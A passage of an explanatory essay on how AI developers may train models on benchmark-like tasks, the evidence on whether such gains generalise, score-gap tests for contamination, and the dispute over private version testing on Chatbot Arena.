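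Other teams automate more of the work. *Verifiable Environments Are LEGO Bricks* (2026) describes chaining environments so that the answer to one problem becomes the input to the next. *CUA-Gym* (2026) describes a system that builds imitation websites where models can practise using a computer.

Some training sets openly follow the format of a benchmark. In *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026) report training an open model, Kimi K2.7 Code, on 1,700 programming tasks from their employer, Surge AI. Of these, 1,000 have the format of SWE-bench, and the other 700 are in the style of Terminal-Bench and require a finished piece of work in a command-line environment. The researchers checked that no task overlapped with the benchmarks they later used, so this was training on the test task without contamination. They say they did not select either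 group of tasks to improve a benchmark score.

The evidence about the largest companies is weaker. Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs the AI company SSI, discussed their training in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He said he had heard that all the companies have teams producing new training environments. He thought developers take ideas for these environments from the tests they want to do well on at release, perhaps without meaning to. He offered this as a possible reason why models do so well on hard tests and yet, when asked to fix a bug, may introduce a second one and then bring back the first.

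*ARC-AGI-3* states a belief that leading models were trained on huge numbers of ARC-like puzzles, "either incidentally or intentionally", but this is also unproven. So we know that some developers train on tasks in benchmark formats, but not whether the largest companies choose tasks to raise particular scores. It would be surprising if none of them ever did.

### Two views of what the training produces

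*ARC-AGI-3* says that today's reasoning models can automate work in an area if they know enough about it and their answers can be checked exactly. It concludes that the models still depend on task-specific training, but now learn chains of reasoning for each kind of task instead of the answers. People, by contrast, can reason about things they know little about. As with the 300 patterns of maths problem, a model that has practised enough similar tasks may have little need to adapt.

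GPT-6 Astra later scored 62.7% in the Standard harness, which is hard to reconcile with this view unless OpenAI trained Astra on many similar games. Outsiders can't check whether it did.

Sutskever made a similar argument with a story about two students. One practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best, while the other practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Patel expected the second student to have the better career, and Sutskever agreed. He thinks models are like the first student, only more so, because developers collect every competition problem they can find and then generate more.

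Zeng and colleagues take the opposite view, that training on more environments builds reasoning ability that carries over to new ones. Mehta and colleagues argue that their model learned "a way of finishing work" rather than facts about particular subjects. Both sides accept that training helps on similar tasks, but they disagree about how different a new task can be before the training stops helping.

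### Experiments in which the gains carried over

Mehta and colleagues tested their model on six programming benchmarks before and after the training.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Before | After | Difference from the training tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro | 731 | 60.1% | 64.8% | Same format |
| DeepSWE | 113 | 31.0% | 43.4% | Larger features to build |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 89 | 67.4% | 82.0% | Same format, new harness |
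| Terminal-Bench 3 | 74 | 1.4% | 12.1% | Harder tasks, with internet access |
| Terminal-Bench 4 | 66 | 0.0% | 7.6% | A revision of Terminal-Bench 3 |
| SWE-Marathon | 20 | 5.0% | 25.0% | Projects lasting hours, new harness |

DeepSWE, SWE-Marathon and the two newest versions of Terminal-Bench came out after the researchers had collected their training tasks, so the tasks can't have been modelled on those tests.

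The grading helps explain what the model learned. On the SWE-bench-style tasks, a solution's score was the fraction of the requested checks it passed, but breaking a feature that already worked reduced the score to zero, even if every check passed. Before training, the model's failures on DeepSWE were mostly near misses, and half of the failed attempts passed at least 86% of the tests for the new feature. In the examples the researchers read, the trained model was better at following the whole specification and checking that old features still worked, which are useful habits in almost any programming job.

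The result has limits. The researchers ran each benchmark only once with the trained model, and the gain on SWE-Marathon was from one completed project to five. Surge AI also has an interest in showing that its tasks work. Since all six benchmarks test programming, the table shows only that practice at programming helped with other programming. Mehta and colleagues also cite earlier work by their group in which training on office tasks, with no software engineering, raised a model's score on SWE-Bench Pro from 20.5% to 26.3%. That is better evidence of generality, because office tasks have much less in common with software engineering.

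Zeng and colleagues tested breadth more directly. They took a small model, with 1.5 billion weights, that was barely improving any more on its original training data. Training it on all 400 environments raised its average score on six benchmarks of maths, programming and logic by 3.37 points, compared with 0.49 points from continuing the original training with more than three times the computation. In a separate experiment, they held back 50 environments for testing, and the model did better on them as the number of training environments grew.

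Training on a wider variety of tasks doesn't always help much. *Forge* (2026) reports that a model trained on ten kinds of optimisation problem scored 53.6 on unrelated tests, against 53.0 for one trained on three kinds. The difference is small, though the paper treats it as strong evidence for variety. *Environment Scaling for Interactive Agentic Experience Collection* (2025), a survey, warns of diminishing returns from simply adding more varied environments.

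### Experiments in which they mostly did not

In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained two Qwen models, with 3 billion and 7 billion weights, in one environment at a time and tested them in five: a shopping site, a search task, a crafting game, a simulated household and a grid world. On average, the smaller model gained about 51 points in the environment it was trained in and 3.32 points in the other four. The larger model gained about 41 points in its training environment and 3.44 in the others.

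The averages don't show how widely the effects varied between tasks. Training on the search task raised the larger model's shopping score by 18.48 points, because both tasks depend on choosing good queries. Training in the grid world, BabyAI, cut the same model's shopping score from 28.59 to 10.25. BabyAI lists the available actions at every step, and the researchers found that the model had learned to rely on the list.

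These models are far smaller than Kimi K2.7 Code, which has a trillion weights, and each was trained in only one environment. When Xi and colleagues trained a model on all five environments together, it did well in all of them. But this left no unfamiliar environment to test it in, so the result can't show whether the model had become more general or had learned five separate skills.

How similar two tasks look is a poor guide to whether training on one will help with the other. In *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) found that training on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, prepared a model better for a simulated science laboratory than training on simulated household tasks did, although the household tasks look much more like the laboratory ones. This complicates any rule against training on tasks that resemble a benchmark, because the most helpful training tasks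 may not resemble it.

The same training can also affect two models differently. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, trained a Qwen model and a Gemma model on the same 48,000 maths problems. Both got better at maths, but on many other tasks one improved where the other got worse. The researchers think reinforcement learning mainly changes how often a model uses each of its problem-solving strategies. A model would then improve on a new task if the strategies it now favours suit that task, and get worse if it now rarely uses the strategy the task needs. Across 240 questions, the average number of different strategies in Qwen's sampled answers to each question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. The model may also have learned some new strategies, since 12.7% of the trained model's answers used a strategy absent from the original model's 16 attempts at the same question.

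How well gains carry over to other tasks also depends on the training method. In an experiment in *PhysFieldBench* (2026), a test of reasoning about physical fields, training on the correct answers raised a model's score from −8.1 to 58.2 on the kinds of task used in training, but its score on other kinds reached only 16.2. Reinforcement learning on a version already trained on worked reasoning raised the score from 28.7 to 45.4 on the kinds used in training and from 22.3 to 33.3 on the others, a gain about two-thirds as large.

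On this evidence, a model trained on many benchmark-like tasks can still be general, but the number of training tasks doesn't show that it is. In the example with 500 kinds of task, tests unlike the 40 familiar benchmarks would be much better evidence of generality than scores on those 40, although outsiders usually don't know which 40 they are.

### Predicting one score from the others

Evaluators can look for signs of targeted preparation by predicting a model's score on one benchmark from its scores on others. If the actual score is far higher than predicted, something has helped the model on that benchmark in particular.

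*ConStat* (2024) defines contamination formally. The tester ranks the suspect model among a set of reference models on a reference benchmark. The model's expected score on the benchmark under investigation is the score a model at that rank gets there. ConStat calls the model contaminated if its actual score exceeds the expected one by more than a chosen margin. Because this definition uses only scores, it can also apply to a model that trained on tasks resembling the test items but never saw the items themselves.

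A straight line is enough to show how the test works. In this invented example, five reference models average 40%, 50%, 60%, 70% and 80% on ten other benchmarks, and score 45%, 50%, 60%, 70% and 75% on the university's maths benchmark. The line that fits them best is

expected maths score = 12 + 0.8 × average on the other benchmarks

and it is never wrong by more than 2 points. A new model, Elm, averages 65% on the other benchmarks, so its expected maths score is 64%. It actually scores 82%, a gap of 18 points. Five models are a small sample, but even so, a standard 95% prediction range for Elm runs only from about 58% to 70%.

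The gap may exist because the developer trained Elm on the test problems or similar ones, or because Elm is unusually good at maths. More tests can help distinguish between these explanations.

| Test | Expected | Good at maths in general | Trained on lookalikes | Memorised the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University's maths benchmark | 64% | 82% | 82% | 82% |
| New word problems of the same kind | 64% | 81% | 80% | 65% |
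| Geometry and proofs | 50% | 67% | 52% | 50% |

Real results will be less clear, because training on benchmark-like tasks may also improve a model's geometry performance a little, and a developer may have prepared for the geometry test too.

Specialisms like this do exist. In *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, Epoch AI looked for common factors behind models' benchmark scores. The largest factor accounted for about half the variation and looked like general capability. The second was high for models that did well at long computer tasks and badly at vision and advanced maths. The five models with the highest scores on it were all versions of Anthropic's Claude. This second factor was only borderline significant, but it fits Anthropic's known focus on programming agents. A gap test could therefore flag Claude on a computer-use benchmark even if Anthropic had never prepared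 it for that benchmark.

### When a developer targets everything

The gap test works only if the developer did not target most of the other benchmarks. Suppose Elm's developer had prepared it for all eleven benchmarks and gained 18 points on each. Its average on the other ten would be 83%, the expected maths score would rise to 78.4%, and the gap would shrink from 18 points to 3.6, which is too small to raise suspicion. Preparing for the maths benchmark and five of the other ten would leave a gap of 10.8 points. If the developers of the reference models had done the same, the line would also move, and the test would miss even more targeting.

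High correlations between benchmarks don't prove that models are general. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between benchmarks in different ones. Some of this correlation comes from comparing models released years apart, since a much newer model is better at almost everything. But in the study of 61 models, tuning the models equally made the common factor stronger, which suggests that unequal training on benchmark-like tasks doesn't fully explain it.

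Epoch AI describes two possible explanations for the common factor. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on very different tasks, so a developer who improves it improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers work on each one because their customers want models that can do many things. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds, so they can't be used to tell which explanation is right. ARC Prize's revenue condition has the same weakness, because a company might satisfy many customers by training for each need separately.

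The difference may not matter to someone who uses a model only for common tasks, but it matters a great deal for predicting how the model will handle a task that no developer thought to include in training. Epoch AI suggests testing models on something unusual and checking whether the scores follow the common factor, but acknowledges that outsiders don't know what is unusual for a model whose training they can't see.

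### Choosing the best of 27

A developer can also fit a model to a benchmark by testing several versions and releasing the one that scores best. The best-known dispute over this practice concerns Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors enter a prompt, compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The operator, LMArena, turns the votes into ratings that account for the strength of each model's opponents.

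In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) report that some companies tested several versions privately and published only the best score. They attribute 27 private versions to Meta in the weeks before it released Llama 4, and 10 to Google. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which enters its own models on the leaderboard.

Choosing the best of several scores selects for luck as well as quality. If 27 identical models each had a rating with a standard error of 10 points, the highest rating would be about 20 points too high on average. Singh and colleagues tried this on a small scale by entering two identical copies of a Cohere model. The copies received ratings of 1069 and 1052, with four other models ranked between them.

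In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena objected that these two ratings have overlapping margins of error, so the difference is ordinary noise. That is true, but a developer who can pick the higher rating benefits from the noise. LMArena estimated the benefit at about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, and said it disappears as new votes come in. It also denied favouring anyone, saying any company could test as many versions as the system had room for.

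The two sides also disagreed about training on Chatbot Arena data. Singh and colleagues fine-tuned a model on mixtures containing different shares of this data. As the share rose from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. LMArena replied that ArenaHard uses a fixed set of 500 prompts and an AI judge, so the result is not evidence about human votes. Singh and colleagues point to a 98.6% correlation between ArenaHard and Chatbot Arena, but that correlation may not hold for a model tuned on Chatbot Arena data.

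In a statement reproduced by the programmer Simon Willison (2025), LMArena confirmed that the version of Llama 4 Maverick on its leaderboard was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" and said that Meta should have made this clearer. LMArena then added Meta's publicly released version.

The site, now called Arena, still lets companies test several versions privately. Under the April 2026 rules in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, a score from private testing remains preliminary until enough people have voted on the released model. A company that wants a rating before release must confirm in writing that the public will get the same model.

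New votes remove the advantage of a lucky score, but a model that its developer has tuned to the tastes of Arena's visitors keeps its advantage. According to The Decoder, the operators think it is good if testing helps companies build models that millions of people prefer. That is a reasonable defence of a leaderboard that measures what its visitors like, but it doesn't make a high rating good evidence of general capability.
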